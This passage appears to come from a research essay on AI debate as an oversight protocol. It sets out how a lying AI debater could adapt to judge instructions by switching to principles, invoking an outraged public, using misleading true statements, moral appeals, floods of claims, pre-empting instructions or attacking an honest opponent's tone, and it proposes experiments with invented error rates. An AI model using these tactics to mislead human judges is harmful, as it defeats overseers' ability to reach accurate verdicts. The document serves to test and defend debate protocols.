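The social result was the opposite of what was predicted because the abstract answers also differed from the concrete ones in how positive they sounded. Once the researchers corrected for this, the effect was 0.006. Another project, *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), repeated 20 randomly chosen published studies with 6,513 people in total, and 19 failed to replicate.

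*The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, a commentary defending the theory against the 27-country test, argues that many participants were inattentive or were not native speakers of the language used, and that some of the manipulations were weak or confusing. It also reports a new experiment in which distance in time did have an effect. Calderon and colleagues tested only whether distance makes thinking more abstract, not whether it affects judgements and behaviour. Some results on moral thinking fit the theory. In *The effects of psychological distance on spontaneous justice inferences*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2022) showed 68 Chinese students sentences about unnamed people, some of which implied that an act was just or unjust. The students had to say whether a word such as "unjust" had appeared in the sentence. The implication slowed their answers by 124 milliseconds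 if they believed the events had happened 5,000 kilometres away, and by 40 milliseconds if they believed the events had happened nearby. This suggests that they noticed injustice more readily from afar, but the experiment was small and did not test whether a principle would persuade them.

Construal-level theory is therefore too shaky to predict what a distanced judge will do, but the tactic could work even if the theory is wrong. If stepping back dulls the judge's feelings, the child's story loses force, while a principle that never depended on those feelings loses little. The principle may then be the debater's best option only because the story has become less persuasive.

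The effect of distancing may also depend on the kind of emotion. *Emotion Regulation by Psychological Distance and Level of Abstraction* found that distance reduced basic emotions by 0.64 standard deviations, but reduced emotions that depend on more abstract judgements, such as self-conscious ones, by only 0.29. Anger and disgust normally count as basic, but outrage over a broken principle may behave more like the abstract emotions. If so, switching to a principle would also protect the outrage from distancing.

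To test the tactic, a researcher can write two versions of the liar's speeches with the same facts and length, one built around a concrete story and the other around a principle. The honest debater should see and answer the version it faces. As before, each side should be the liar in half of the cases. Judges read one version, with or without the self-distancing instruction, and decide what the trial found. Suppose they make these invented rates of error:

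| Liar's framing | No instruction | Self-distancing |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete story | 40% | 30% |
| General principle | 36% | 36% |

An uninformed liar would tell the story, because it misleads more judges who have no instruction. The instruction would then seem to cut error by 10 points. An informed liar would switch to the principle, for an adaptation loss of

36 − 30 = 6 points,

which leaves a benefit of 4. Here the instruction has no effect on the principle, and the designer could keep it while adding a defence against principled speeches. If the last cell were 43% instead, the instruction would be making the principle more persuasive, as construal-level theory predicts. The remaining benefit would be 40 − 43 = −3 points, and the designer should reword the instruction or drop it.

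Judges can also rate how much they thought about the principle and how much about the circumstances, as the 83 students did. In a separate set of debates, debaters who know about the instruction should write their own speeches, so the researcher can count how often they appeal to principles unprompted.

Arguing from principle is legitimate, because a principle may be exactly what the judge should consider when choosing between the child and the programme. The test therefore counts only errors about the trial.

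### An onlooker who is already outraged

The instruction asks the judge to imagine a detached observer but might not describe that observer. A debater can then supply the description by suggesting that anyone outside the hospital would be appalled. The judge sets aside their own anger but takes on the anger of the imagined observer.

Japanese research gives some reason to expect this to work. *Perceived Shared Condemnation Intensifies Punitive Moral Emotions* (Konishi, Oe and colleagues, 2017) reports three studies of how people react when they believe that others also condemn an act. Two are correlational. In one, 237 students read about violations such as downloading music illegally or wearing everyday clothes to a wedding. Violations that they expected more people to condemn also provoked more outrage (r = 0.78 across 30 scenarios) and more disgust (r = 0.58). In the other, 687 adults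 recalled a real wrong they had witnessed, and the correlations were much weaker (r = 0.27 for outrage and 0.25 for disgust). Neither result shows that perceiving shared condemnation causes outrage, because outraged people may assume that everyone else is outraged too.

In the remaining study, an experiment, Konishi and colleagues gave 102 students six scenarios. They told the students that most earlier participants had thought the act extremely bad in some scenarios and not terribly bad in others. When the students believed that others condemned the act, they reported more outrage and were more willing to fine the offender, even though the experimenter had told them not to conform. Both effects were small, accounting for about 2% of the variation. Disgust, empathy for the offender, and willingness to tell the offender about a dropped wallet did not change significantly.

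The main comparison was between condemnation and reassurance, so part of the difference may have come from reassurance lowering outrage. If so, an honest debater could also lower a judge's outrage by pointing out that people disagree about the case. The students had no reason to doubt the source that told them what a majority thought, but a judge may discount the same claim from a debater who is trying to win.

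A suitable test uses three versions of the liar's last speech: one that leaves out other people's opinions, one that describes an outraged public, and one that describes a divided public. Half the judges of each version would receive the self-distancing instruction. If describing an outraged public raises error by 3 points among judges without the instruction and by 9 among those with it, the instruction accounts for 6 of the 9 points. Judges would then describe the observer they imagined and estimate how many people would condemn the hospital. If the debater's claim worked by giving judges an observer to imagine, misled judges should tend to describe an angry one.

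The designer can make this harder by describing the observer in the instruction, for example as someone who has read both sides and does not know what anyone else thinks. The verbal version of self-distancing, in which judges refer to themselves by name, may be safer still because they don't need to imagine another person. The designer could also require debaters to give evidence for any claim about public opinion, so that the opponent can check it as a factual claim. A debater might instead urge the judge to refuse the instruction, which is a different attack and needs its own test.

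### Taking each party's viewpoint

A broader countermeasure is to replace the single observer with everyone the decision affects. The judge would write a sentence about what each of them stands to lose under either choice, covering the child, the child's family and the people the programme should save. A judge who has done this for the ten strangers is likely to notice that their lives have no price either. An imagined crowd of outraged onlookers would also influence the judge less, because they aren't on the list of people affected.

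The evidence for this counter is indirect. Grossmann and Kross count considering other people's perspectives as part of wise reasoning, and *Training for Wisdom*, by Grossmann, Dorfman and colleagues, also counts attempts to integrate those perspectives. But both papers measured this reasoning as a possible result of self-distancing, and did not test whether asking people directly to take several viewpoints leads to better decisions.

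The counter could undo the self-distancing it is supposed to repair. Konishi and colleagues left identifiable victims out of their scenarios because concern for a victim causes anger on the victim's behalf, which they distinguish from moral outrage. Asking the judge to see the case through the eyes of a named child may bring back the feelings that the instruction had reduced, while the ten strangers remain harder to picture. Judges should therefore consider each party as an outside observer would, in random order and with equally detailed descriptions.

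The list is hard to write fairly, because one sentence for all ten strangers makes them seem equal to one child, while a separate sentence for each stranger favours the programme. Debaters would also try to add parties who help their side, so the designer should fix the list before they write their speeches and show it to both of them.

The test would compare judges given no instruction, the observer instruction or the list of parties. Each group would read speeches built around a story, a principle or an outraged public. Debaters writing for judges with the list must know that the judges have it. For the disputed trial, the designer can choose the version that produces the fewest errors. For the choice between the child and the programme, two groups of judges could use different lists. If their verdicts differed widely, the hospital would know that the outcome depended on which list the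 judges used.

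## Testing an accuracy prompt

An accuracy prompt reminds the judge to consider whether claims are true. Unlike a delay or a self-distancing instruction, it does not target the judge's anger. Researchers have tried such prompts on millions of people, but nearly all of those people were deciding what to share on social media rather than judging a debate.

### Why a reminder might work

Most people say they want to share only accurate news, and they can often tell true headlines from false ones when asked. Yet what they choose to share depends only slightly on whether it is true. The proposed explanation is that people scrolling through a feed think about what is funny, shocking or good for their side instead of what is accurate, and that a reminder brings accuracy back to mind.

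The psychologists Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, who helped develop accuracy prompts, pooled 20 experiments by their own group, with 26,863 American participants in total. Participants saw true and false headlines about politics or COVID-19 and said how likely they were to share each one. Some first received a prompt, most often a request to rate the accuracy of a single unrelated headline. Prompts cut the intention to share false headlines by 10% and had no significant effect on the intention to share true ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average gap between intentions to share true and false headlines grew from 0.055 to 0.095. This relative improvement is large mainly because the initial gap was so small.

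The prompts reduced sharing most for headlines that seemed implausible. Across the 15 experiments with suitable data, the correlation between a headline's apparent accuracy and the prompt's effect on sharing it was 0.77. A reminder therefore seems to help people use a suspicion they already have. A judge who has no idea which debater is right about the hospital's trial may have no such suspicion.

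Other researchers have had more mixed results. Van der Linden and Roozenbeek describe a replication that found no effect in its first sample but a significant one after the team expanded the sample to almost 1,600 people. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, says the effect is small and did not appear in every study.

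Researchers have also disagreed about whether prompts work on American conservatives. *On the Efficacy of Accuracy Prompts Across Partisan Lines*, a joint analysis by two opposing teams, covered 21 studies with 27,828 people. The teams ran the analysis in 70 ways, and in all 70 the prompts improved what Republicans or conservatives chose to share. The effect differed significantly by party in half of the analyses, and it was stronger among Democrats where people were asked to rate a single headline. A designer should check whether a prompt works equally well on judges who start out favouring the child and judges who start out favouring the programme.

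Two field trials tested prompts on people who were using social media as usual. *Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads* (Lin and Pennycook, 2024) describes a trial with 33 million people in which Facebook replaced a few of the advertisements shown to some users with accuracy prompts. Among those who had shared misinformation in the previous week, the proportion who did so again within an hour of the first prompt fell by a relative 2.6%, or about six fewer people in every 10,000. The researchers detected no effect over the full three weeks. In a similar trial with 75,763 people on Twitter, treated users saw about three prompts a day for more than a week. Among active users who had shared misinformation before, the probability of sharing low-quality content fell by between 3.7% and 6.3%.

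Small effects over short periods are easy to misread. In *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*, Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues (2025) ran Twitter campaigns with a video about emotional manipulation and found that analysing different time windows could produce opposite, statistically significant results. Their data were very noisy because only about 7.5% of the targeted users may have seen the video. A debate avoids the problem of choosing a time window because the judge gives one verdict at a known time. The Facebook result is still a reason to show the prompt just before that verdict rather than at the start of the debate.

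### A judge who is already trying to be right

In all of these studies, the prompt led people to consider something they had been neglecting. The judge in the hospital debate has already been asked what the trial found, so a reminder to think about accuracy repeats the assignment and may add little or nothing.

*Trust issues*, a study of how adolescents treat online sources, measured both kinds of decision. Older adolescents who received an accuracy prompt were less likely to share inaccurate websites and more likely to share accurate ones, but the prompt did not change which sources they trusted. The researchers think their trust task may have been too different from the sharing tasks for which the prompt was designed. Judging a debate also differs from those tasks, so the prompt may not help there either. The effect can be narrow even within social media. *Examining accuracy-prompt efficacy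 in combination with using colored borders* found that prompts improved the news people shared but did not affect what they "liked".

There is some contrary evidence. *Combating misinformation* compared nine interventions on 33,233 Americans and found that many of them improved judgements of accuracy as well as sharing. Some of the nine, such as tips on digital literacy, teach people what to look for, which a reminder alone does not. The APA's consensus statement also describes research in which paying people to be accurate improved their judgements of headlines and reduced partisan bias, mainly because they became more willing to accept true stories that conflicted with their politics. That suggests people can be more accurate than they usually are. However, payment is a stronger incentive than a reminder, and the $15 bonus in Recchia's experiment did not stop people from growing more confident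 in wrong answers.

Trying to be right is also a weak defence against a persuasive AI system. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI adviser. When participants never learned the correct answers, an adviser that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, and one that was always right persuaded them 38% of the time. When they learned the correct answer after each conversation, the figures were 21% and 67%. There was no opposing debater, so these figures do not carry over to debate. But the participants already had the goal that an accuracy prompt is meant to supply, and they did better when they found out they had been misled.

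Before testing any adaptation, a designer should therefore test whether the accuracy prompt improves judges' verdicts or only what they would share. Judges would read debates by uninformed debaters and receive the accuracy prompt, a neutral reminder of the same length, or nothing. Half of each group would decide what the trial found, and the other half would say which debater's account they would pass on to a colleague. If the prompt improves only what judges would pass on, it works as it does on social media and is of no use in this protocol.

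### Outrage and reasons other than accuracy

Even a judge who can tell which account is true may have other reasons for choosing the false one. McLoughlin, Brady and colleagues (2024), in *Misinformation exploits outrage to spread online*, analysed more than a million links on Facebook and 44,529 tweets. Links from unreliable news sources drew more outrage than links from trustworthy ones, and links that drew more outrage tended to be shared more, whichever kind of source they came from. People were also more likely to share a link without opening it if it had attracted many angry reactions, though other emotional reactions had a similar association.

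Two experiments tested the causal effect of outrage, using headlines that fact-checkers had rated true or false. In one, 730 people were more willing to share headlines that provoked outrage, whether or not they were true. In the other, 745 people rated the headlines' accuracy, and outrage did not significantly affect how well they told true from false. The interval around that estimate was wide (−0.38 to 0.68, compared with an overall ability of 0.65), so there could still be a substantial effect in either direction.

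McLoughlin and colleagues did not test an accuracy prompt, but they conclude that such prompts may do little against this kind of misinformation, because people share it to show loyalty to a group or to take a moral stance, and it can serve those purposes without being true. Pennycook and Rand's group instead expects prompts to help most where emotional or moral content has distracted people from accuracy. The two groups disagree about whether outraged people have forgotten about accuracy or have stopped giving it priority.

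Pit (2025), in *Accuracy prompts increase discrimination ability in news sharing*, provides some evidence that a reminder does not affect these other motives. She reanalysed an experiment from 16 countries, using people's attitudes to COVID-19 vaccines. The prompt improved their ability to share true headlines and hold back false ones by 0.11, from a starting level of 0.73. They were much worse at this when headlines agreed with their attitudes (−0.43), and the prompt did not reduce this difference. It may likewise fail to reduce the bias of an angry judge who wants the hospital's trial to have failed.

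A judge has no followers to impress, so some motives for sharing should matter less in a debate. They could matter more if the verdict is public, as on an ethics committee whose members know how each other voted. To find out which explanation fits, a researcher can offer some judges a bonus for a correct verdict, give others only the prompt, and keep all the verdicts private. If both the bonus and the prompt reduce error after an inflammatory speech, inattention was probably the problem. If only the bonus does, the judges could tell which account was true but had not given that enough weight. If neither does, the speech probably misled the judges, and they need help with the evidence rather than a reminder.

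### True statements that mislead

If the prompt does make judges check what debaters say, a debater that knows this can stop saying false things and use true ones that help its side. If deaths fell overall in the hospital's trial but rose at two of its twelve sites, the debater for the child's treatment can talk about those two sites. The judge checks the claim, finds that it's true, and may trust the debater more.

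Research on vaccine news shows how much a misleading impression can matter. In *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*, Allen, Watts and Rand (2024) used experiments with 18,725 people, covering headlines from 130 vaccine stories, to estimate the effects of 13,206 links. How strongly a headline suggested that the vaccine was harmful predicted its effect on people's intention to get vaccinated. This held whether or not the headline was true, according to CIDRAP's *Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance*.

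The study's best-known result is less relevant to debate. Allen and colleagues estimated that sceptical stories which fact-checkers had not flagged lowered vaccination intentions by 2.28 percentage points per Facebook user, compared with 0.05 points for flagged misinformation, a 46-fold difference. That difference comes from exposure, because flagged posts received only 0.3% of the views. One headline about a doctor who died two weeks after a vaccination had 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged posts together. The judge in a debate reads every speech, so only the effect per view matters, and flagged posts did more harm per view.

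A second result also suggests that debaters become less persuasive when they give up lies. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), AI models free to lie could strengthen people's belief in conspiracy theories about as readily as weaken it. Instructing the models to provide only accurate information dramatically reduced their ability to strengthen it. An accuracy prompt may therefore still help the judge, even if it makes a lying debater switch to misleading true statements. How much it helps depends on the case. A conspiracy theory may have few true facts in its favour, while a medical trial with a dozen sites will usually offer some for each side.

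AI models slant the truth in this way even without being trained to. In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) gave 12 model configurations the same six true facts about a decision, three favourable and three unfavourable, and asked for a short summary. In one version, the model was also given an institution's goal, such as raising enrolment. Models given the goal tended to put favourable facts earlier and make unfavourable ones sound milder, as when a cost of $8,900 becomes "just $8,900", but they included nearly the same facts. A debater trained to win would have a stronger incentive to do this than a model that was only told about a goal.

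The test needs two versions of the liar's speeches, both arguing for the same wrong answer about the trial. One version relies on a false statement, and the other uses only true ones. Judges read one of the versions, with or without the prompt. As in the earlier tests, the honest debater answers the version it faces, and in this test it can simply give the total for all twelve sites. Researchers should also record which pages of the report judges open. If the prompt leads judges to open the page about the two sites but not the page with the total, they are checking more but still missing the figure they need.

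### Moving the dispute to values

An accuracy prompt applies only to claims that can be true or false. If the judge is likely to check a debater's account of the trial, the debater can spend less time on the trial and more on what a decent hospital owes a sick child. That moral appeal has no bearing on whether deaths fell, but it gives the judge nothing to check and the opponent nothing to refute.

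The evidence that this would work is indirect. McLoughlin's finding that outrage helps true and false headlines alike suggests that moral appeals can succeed without factual support, and Pit's finding suggests that an accuracy prompt does not make people less drawn to conclusions they welcome. But *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found that AI models were less persuasive when told to appeal to people's moral values than when simply told to be as persuasive as possible. Its participants had received no accuracy prompt, however, and a prompt might make moral appeals relatively more attractive to a debater by making factual ones riskier.

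To see whether debaters discover the tactic, a researcher can measure how much of each speech is about the trial and compare uninformed debaters with informed ones. An AI model could do the measuring, but people should check a sample of its decisions. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) uses a model to audit the speeches of an AI prosecutor in simulated criminal trials. The model receives the definition of one persuasion technique and decides whether the speech uses it, regardless of whether the speech is convincing.

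The natural counter is to ask the judge two separate questions. After all the speeches, one group of judges would say what the trial found and then choose between the child and the programme. A second group would give one overall verdict and then say what they think the trial found. If speeches about values raise factual error only in the second group, separating the questions is enough. If they raise it in both, the judges' moral views are affecting how they read the evidence, and the designer might give the factual question to different judges who never see the moral argument.

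### More facts than a judge can check

A debater can supply too many facts instead of avoiding them. Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 AI models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 people in the UK, then counted and checked 466,769 of the models' factual claims. The most persuasive of eight strategies was to concentrate on facts and evidence, which moved opinion by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for a basic instruction to persuade. Across the strategies, each extra claim in a conversation was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion.

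Accuracy tended to fall as the number of claims rose. When one version of GPT-4o was told to concentrate on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other strategies. In the conditions that the researchers estimated to be most persuasive, the models made 22 claims per conversation, of which 30% were inaccurate. The average conversation had about six claims, of which 16% were inaccurate.

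The false claims seem to have been a by-product of the persuasion, not its source. When the researchers told one model to make information up, its claims became less accurate but no more persuasive. This is partly reassuring for debate, because it means that density doesn't in itself favour a liar, since an honest debater can use it too. But it also means that judges respond to the amount of apparent evidence without much regard to its quality.

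A prompt cannot give the judge more time. Suppose the liar's case depends on one false claim, and the judge has time to check five claims chosen at random. If the speech contains six claims, the chance of missing the false one is

1 − 5/6 ≈ 17%.

If it contains 22, the chance is

1 − 5/22 ≈ 77%.

An opponent can change these odds by pointing out the false claim, which is the main advantage debate has over the one-sided conversations in this study. But the opponent's speeches are limited too, so a debater that must answer 22 claims may not reach the important one.

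The detective-story judges who relied on physical evidence were right more often, which is a reason to direct judges towards checkable claims. A debater that knows about the prompt can exploit this by making its case look like the kind an accurate judge should prefer. To test this, a researcher can put the same false claim among five true claims in some speeches and twenty in others, keeping the speeches equally long so that length does not explain the result. If the prompt helps with the short list but not the long one, the designer can limit the number of factual claims, or have each debater name the one opposing claim it most wants the judge to check.

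### Feeling objective

A prompt could also do harm by making judges feel more careful than they are. In 2007 the psychologists Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen reported that people who had been led to think of themselves as objective were more likely to favour men over women when assessing applicants for a traditionally male job. They attributed this to people trusting their own thoughts more, including biased ones, when they feel objective. A judge who has just agreed to focus on accuracy might likewise mistake anger at the hospital for insight into the trial.

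That experiment was about hiring, so it only weakly supports a prediction about debates. Van der Linden and Roozenbeek also point out that experiments in which a brief cue changes a later judgement have often failed to replicate. A designer should test for the effect directly by asking judges how confident they are and how objective they think they have been. If the prompt raises both ratings but leaves the error rate unchanged, it is making wrong verdicts harder to question. The prompt's wording might matter, because "Is this claim true?" directs attention to the claim, whereas "Be objective" invites judges to form an opinion of themselves.

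### A more specific prompt

All three adaptations leave the judge with an answer to "Is this true?" that does not settle the dispute. The two sites did have more deaths, the duty to a sick child is not a matter of fact, and most of the 22 claims are correct. A more specific prompt would ask the judge, just before the verdict, to write one sentence on what each side's main claim leaves out and one on which facts the verdict depends on.

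The first question targets the misleading truth. A judge who asks what the figures for two sites leave out should look for the figures for the other ten. The second question targets the other two tactics by giving the judge a reason to set aside moral appeals and minor details. It also makes up for a weakness in the first question. The models in *JANUS* rarely omitted facts, so a debater could mention the total late and in mild language, and a judge looking only for omissions would find none.

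There is a little evidence that specific prompts work. *Good news or bad news?* tested a prompt telling high-school students that positive content was more likely to be misinformation. Their willingness to share misinformation fell significantly, an effect the researchers considered relatively large, but their willingness to share true information also fell slightly. That side effect would be more serious in a debate, where the judge must choose a side. A judge who becomes suspicious of every claim may favour the debater who made fewer. A prompt that names a warning sign also tells debaters what to avoid, which was not a concern with the students.

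To compare the prompts fairly, the researcher should give judges with the general prompt the same amount of time and an equally long writing task. Otherwise the specific prompt might win only because it slows judges down. Suppose the liar can use any of four approaches, and judges make these invented rates of error:

| Liar's approach | No prompt | General prompt | Specific prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
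| False statement | 40% | 30% | 29% |
| Misleading truth | 36% | 36% | 30% |
| Appeal to values | 33% | 35% | 31% |
| Dense detail | 38% | 39% | 33% |

An uninformed liar makes a false statement, because that works best on judges who have no prompt. Against this liar the two prompts look almost the same, reducing error by 10 and 11 points. An informed liar chooses the approach with the highest error in the relevant column. With the general prompt that is dense detail, so the benefit that remains is

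40 − 39 = 1 point.

With the specific prompt it is also dense detail, but the remaining benefit is

40 − 33 = 7 points.

The specific prompt is better in this example because it has no row where error stays high, not because it works better against the original lie. The researcher would then need to tell a new set of debaters about the specific prompt and let them write their own speeches, since they may find an approach that isn't in the table. Judges' written answers help explain the result. If judges who name the total number of deaths as the deciding fact are usually right, and more judges name it with the specific prompt than with the general one, the specific prompt is probably working as intended. If judges name it equally often with both prompts, the improvement has some other cause.

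## Testing attacks on the instruction itself and on the opponent's tone

When the protocol tells a judge to write down what each side leaves out, a debater could try to prevent that by condemning the instruction as immoral, raising it before anyone else does, or using it to discredit an angry opponent. Almost any instruction is open to these attacks because they exploit how people react to being told how to think. No one seems to have tested them in AI debates. The closest evidence comes from research on courts, where judges often tell jurors to disregard something they have already heard.

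### Discrediting the instruction

In the hospital debate, the debater for the child's treatment might argue that staying calm about a dying child is complicity. That argument is irrelevant to whether deaths fell in the trial, but a judge who accepts it has a moral reason to ignore the instruction to stay calm, and may then be more likely to believe a false account of the trial. The debater for the programme could make the same argument about the ten preventable deaths.

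Instructions to disregard something can fail even when nobody attacks them. *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Steblay, Hosch and colleagues, 2006) combined 175 tests from 48 studies with 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence shifted verdicts toward the side it favored, and telling jurors to ignore it did not necessarily remove the effect. *Brain Lessons Limiting Instructions* (2025) cites a 2000 review by Lieberman and Arndt, which concluded that such instructions are "relatively ineffective" at best and may backfire by drawing more attention to the evidence.

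Legal training only partly protects judges from the influence of evidence they must ignore. Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski (2005), in *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?*, gave hypothetical cases to 265 sitting judges. In one, a consultant claimed that a film studio had promised him a producer's credit. Some judges also read part of a taped conversation in which he admitted to his lawyer that he had never asked for one. Of the judges who didn't know about the tape, 55.6% ruled for the consultant. Of those who read the excerpt but ruled it privileged, and so had to ignore it, 29.2% did, close to the 25% among judges who admitted it as evidence.

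The same thing happened in a sexual assault case. Of the judges who knew nothing about the complainant's sexual history, 49.1% convicted, compared with 20% of those who had read about it and excluded it. These comparisons are slightly uneven because the judges chose whether to exclude the evidence, and those who excluded it may have differed from the rest.

The judges did better in other cases. They managed to disregard a confession that the police had obtained after refusing the suspect a lawyer. Learning that a search had uncovered drugs and a murder weapon also made little difference to their rulings. Of the judges who knew the outcome, 27.7% thought the police had grounds for the search, compared with 23.9% of those who did not know, though the experiment could easily have missed a difference of ten points. Wistrich and colleagues suggest that judges may use rules of thumb to assess searches,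 which is one reason to consider structured aids for judges in debates as well.

People told to disregard information may not want to, particularly if nobody has explained why they should. They may also resist the order itself, which psychologists call reactance. People who feel their freedom is being restricted try to restore it, often by doing the opposite of what they were told. Wistrich and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who supported a position largely reversed themselves when told they had "no choice" but to agree with it. Even willing people may struggle, because suppressing a thought means checking whether it has gone, which brings it back. In another experiment, students trying not to think of a white bear thought of one more than once a minute.

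Each explanation suggests a different remedy. If judges are unwilling to follow the instruction, the designer can give a reason for it, since Steblay and colleagues found that jurors may comply more when the courtroom judge does so. In the hospital debate, the designer might say that anger at a hospital can affect how people read a trial report, and that the instruction does not ask anyone to care less about the child. This also answers the charge of complicity before a debater makes it. If the problem is reactance, an invitation may work better than an order. If the problem is suppression, the instruction should give the judge a task, such as finding the table of deaths, instead of telling the judge not to feel something.

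To test the attack, a researcher can write two versions of the liar's speeches that give the same account of the trial, and add to one the claim that calm is complicity. Each judge would read one version, with no instruction, a bare instruction or an instruction with a reason. If the added claim raises error equally in all three groups, it is just more inflammatory material. If it raises error most among judges with the bare instruction, it is undermining that instruction. The third group shows whether giving a reason protects against this. A fourth group could receive the instruction phrased as an invitation. The researcher should also ask judges whether they tried to follow the instruction, to separate those who refused from those who tried and failed.

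### Raising the problem first

Lawyers say a side is "stealing thunder" when it reveals damaging information about itself before the other side can. In two mock trials, with 257 and 148 college students, damaging evidence did less harm when the side it hurt brought it up first, apparently because this made that side more credible.

Dolnik, Case and Williams (2003) found in *Stealing thunder as a courtroom tactic revisited* that the tactic worked even when the side using it did not play down the information. Mock jurors came to see the evidence as less damaging, whether or not the opposing lawyer also mentioned it. But the tactic stopped working when the opposing lawyer told the jurors that the other side had used it on them.

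The tactic may be weaker in a debate. In one later experiment, it reduced guilty verdicts only when mock jurors had little chance to think carefully. A judge with time to open the trial report has a better chance to do so.

A liar in the hospital debate might volunteer that the report's main table shows fewer deaths, then claim that the table is unreliable. By the time the honest debater cites the table, the judge has already heard a reason to dismiss it. A debater who knows the instruction is coming could likewise tell the judge to expect it and predict that a calm reader will agree with its case. A judge who then feels calm may take that feeling as confirmation that the debater is right, and people who feel objective may trust their biased judgements more.

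The debater could also present the coming instruction as an attempt to change the judge's mind. Wood and Quinn (2003), in *Forewarned and Forearmed?*, combined experiments on such warnings. In 17 studies, people who were warned that a message would challenge their views were less persuaded by it than people who were not, by 0.38 standard deviations. In six studies that varied whether the topic had immediate consequences for the participants, resistance averaged 0.92 standard deviations when it did and almost nothing when it did not. Two of the six, both from a single paper, found effects of more than two standard deviations, so the 0.92 average may exaggerate the usual effect.

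An instruction to step back asks an angry judge to move away from a view, though it is not quite a persuasive message. If people resist it as they resist persuasive messages, a debater's warning might have little effect on a judge with no personal stake and a much larger one on the hospital's own ethics committee.

Resistance seems to depend on having time to think of counterarguments. In three of the studies Wood and Quinn reviewed, participants did an unrelated task between the warning and the message, and the warning no longer had a significant effect. The unrelated task, which may keep judges from brooding during a delay, could therefore also weaken a debater's warning if the instruction comes after the task.

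Warnings that mentioned only someone's intention to persuade produced about as much resistance (0.45 standard deviations) as warnings that mentioned only the topic and position (0.42). Reactance theory predicts more resistance to the first kind, so this result is a reason to doubt that gentler wording will be enough to protect an instruction.

The researcher also has to measure the judges' reactions after the instruction, together with the verdict. In 20 studies that measured attitudes before the message arrived, people who had been warned about it moved 0.37 standard deviations towards the position they expected to hear. Wood and Quinn think they did this to avoid feeling gullible later. The shift largely disappeared if the experimenter cancelled the message. A researcher who measured judges' anger after a debater's warning but before the instruction might therefore see anger fall and wrongly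 conclude that the warning was harmless.

A test of stealing thunder needs four versions of the debate about the same damaging fact. In the first, nobody mentions the fact. In the second, only the opponent does. In the third, the debater it hurts raises it first and the opponent repeats it. In the fourth, the opponent also points out the tactic. The debater who makes the admission should be telling the truth in half of the cases, since honest debaters also have weaknesses to admit. If pointing out the tactic makes judges distrust every admission, it will hurt honest debaters as well as manipulative ones. A possible remedy is to require a debater who points out the tactic to cite the page of the report with the evidence against the other debater's excuse.

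The researcher can compare judges who get a speech announcing the coming instruction with judges who get a speech that doesn't mention it, and give half of each group an unrelated task before the instruction arrives.

### When the outraged debater is right

A designer could warn judges before the debate that debaters may use anger to sway them. But judges might then discount every angry debater, including one with good reason to be angry.

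Suppose the hospital did break a promise to treat the child. The debater for the treatment is outraged about this and truthfully reports that the trial found no fall in deaths. Its opponent lies about the trial but doesn't defend the lie. The opponent points out that the judge is supposed to be detached and that the other debater plainly isn't. The judge may then take the angry debater's tone as a reason to doubt its account of the trial.

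The flexible correction model, developed by the psychologists Duane Wegener and Richard Petty, explains how this could happen. As Petty, Wegener and White (1998), in *Flexible Correction Processes in Social Judgment*, describe it, people correct for a bias only if they look for one, find a possible source, have a theory of its direction and size, and are willing and able to adjust for it. They adjust for the bias they think they have, which may differ from the one they really have. In simplified form,

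final judgement = judgement on the evidence alone + actual bias − correction.

A person who overcorrects for a bias ends up biased in the other direction, and correcting for a bias that was never there creates one. An opponent who criticises the angry debater's tone gives the judge a theory of how that tone biases their judgment and encourages a large correction.

In one of the paper's experiments, 56 students read a strong case for compulsory final exams by a speaker who had either praised or insulted their university. When the students had reason to read closely and nothing to distract them, the speaker's attitude hardly affected their support for the exams, which averaged 9.0 for the pleasant speaker and 8.4 for the insulting one on a scale from −16 to 16. Some students were told not to let their feelings about the speaker influence them. They corrected for a bias they barely had, and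 the insulting speaker persuaded them more than the pleasant one did. Each group had only about seven students, so the size of this reversal is very uncertain.

Two other sources describe similar results. *Overcorrection* reports that people preferred a job candidate with one negative reference that turned out to be irrelevant over an otherwise identical candidate who had never had a negative reference. According to *Can Jurors Ignore Inadmissible Evidence*, jurors sometimes try so hard to ignore prejudicial evidence that they slant their thinking in the defendant's favour.

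Partway through the experiment with 56 students, the students' undefeated football team lost to the University of Michigan, where the fictional speaker had worked. The researchers separately analysed the students who took part after the match and found that the instruction had no effect on them. These students also reported making less effort to ignore their feelings about the speaker. Petty and colleagues suggest that people may not correct for negative feelings that are very strong and seem justified. A judge in the hospital debate could therefore make both mistakes, failing to correct for their own outrage at the hospital and overcorrecting for an angry debater.

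A judge can correct by the right amount without examining the evidence more carefully. In the paper's other experiment, with 120 students, strong arguments were more persuasive than weak ones. Telling the students to correct for bias changed their conclusions but did not increase that difference.

Whether judges should correct for outrage depends on what they are deciding. If the hospital really broke its promise, anger about it is apt in Srinivasan's sense, even if staying calm would achieve more. People who have been wronged may then have to choose between responding aptly and getting what they need, which Srinivasan regards as a further injustice. A judge who marks down a debater for justified anger forces that choice on anyone who argues for the family.

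Apt anger can still distort a verdict. The broken promise justifies anger at the hospital, but it is not evidence of how many patients died in the trial, and a judge who is rightly angry may still believe a false account of those deaths. Srinivasan's argument is compatible with this, because it concerns only whether anger fits the wrong. The judge should consider the promise when choosing between the child and the programme, but when deciding what the trial found, the judge should not count their own anger or the debater's for or against either account.

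Every test of a protective measure should therefore include truthful debaters with good reason to be outraged, and should count it as an error when judges reject their true claims. Suppose one debater is outraged, the other attacks its tone, and judges make these invented rates of error about the trial:

| Outraged debater | No instruction, no attack on tone | Instruction and attack on tone |
|---|---|---|
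| Lying | 40% | 28% |
| Telling the truth | 24% | 36% |

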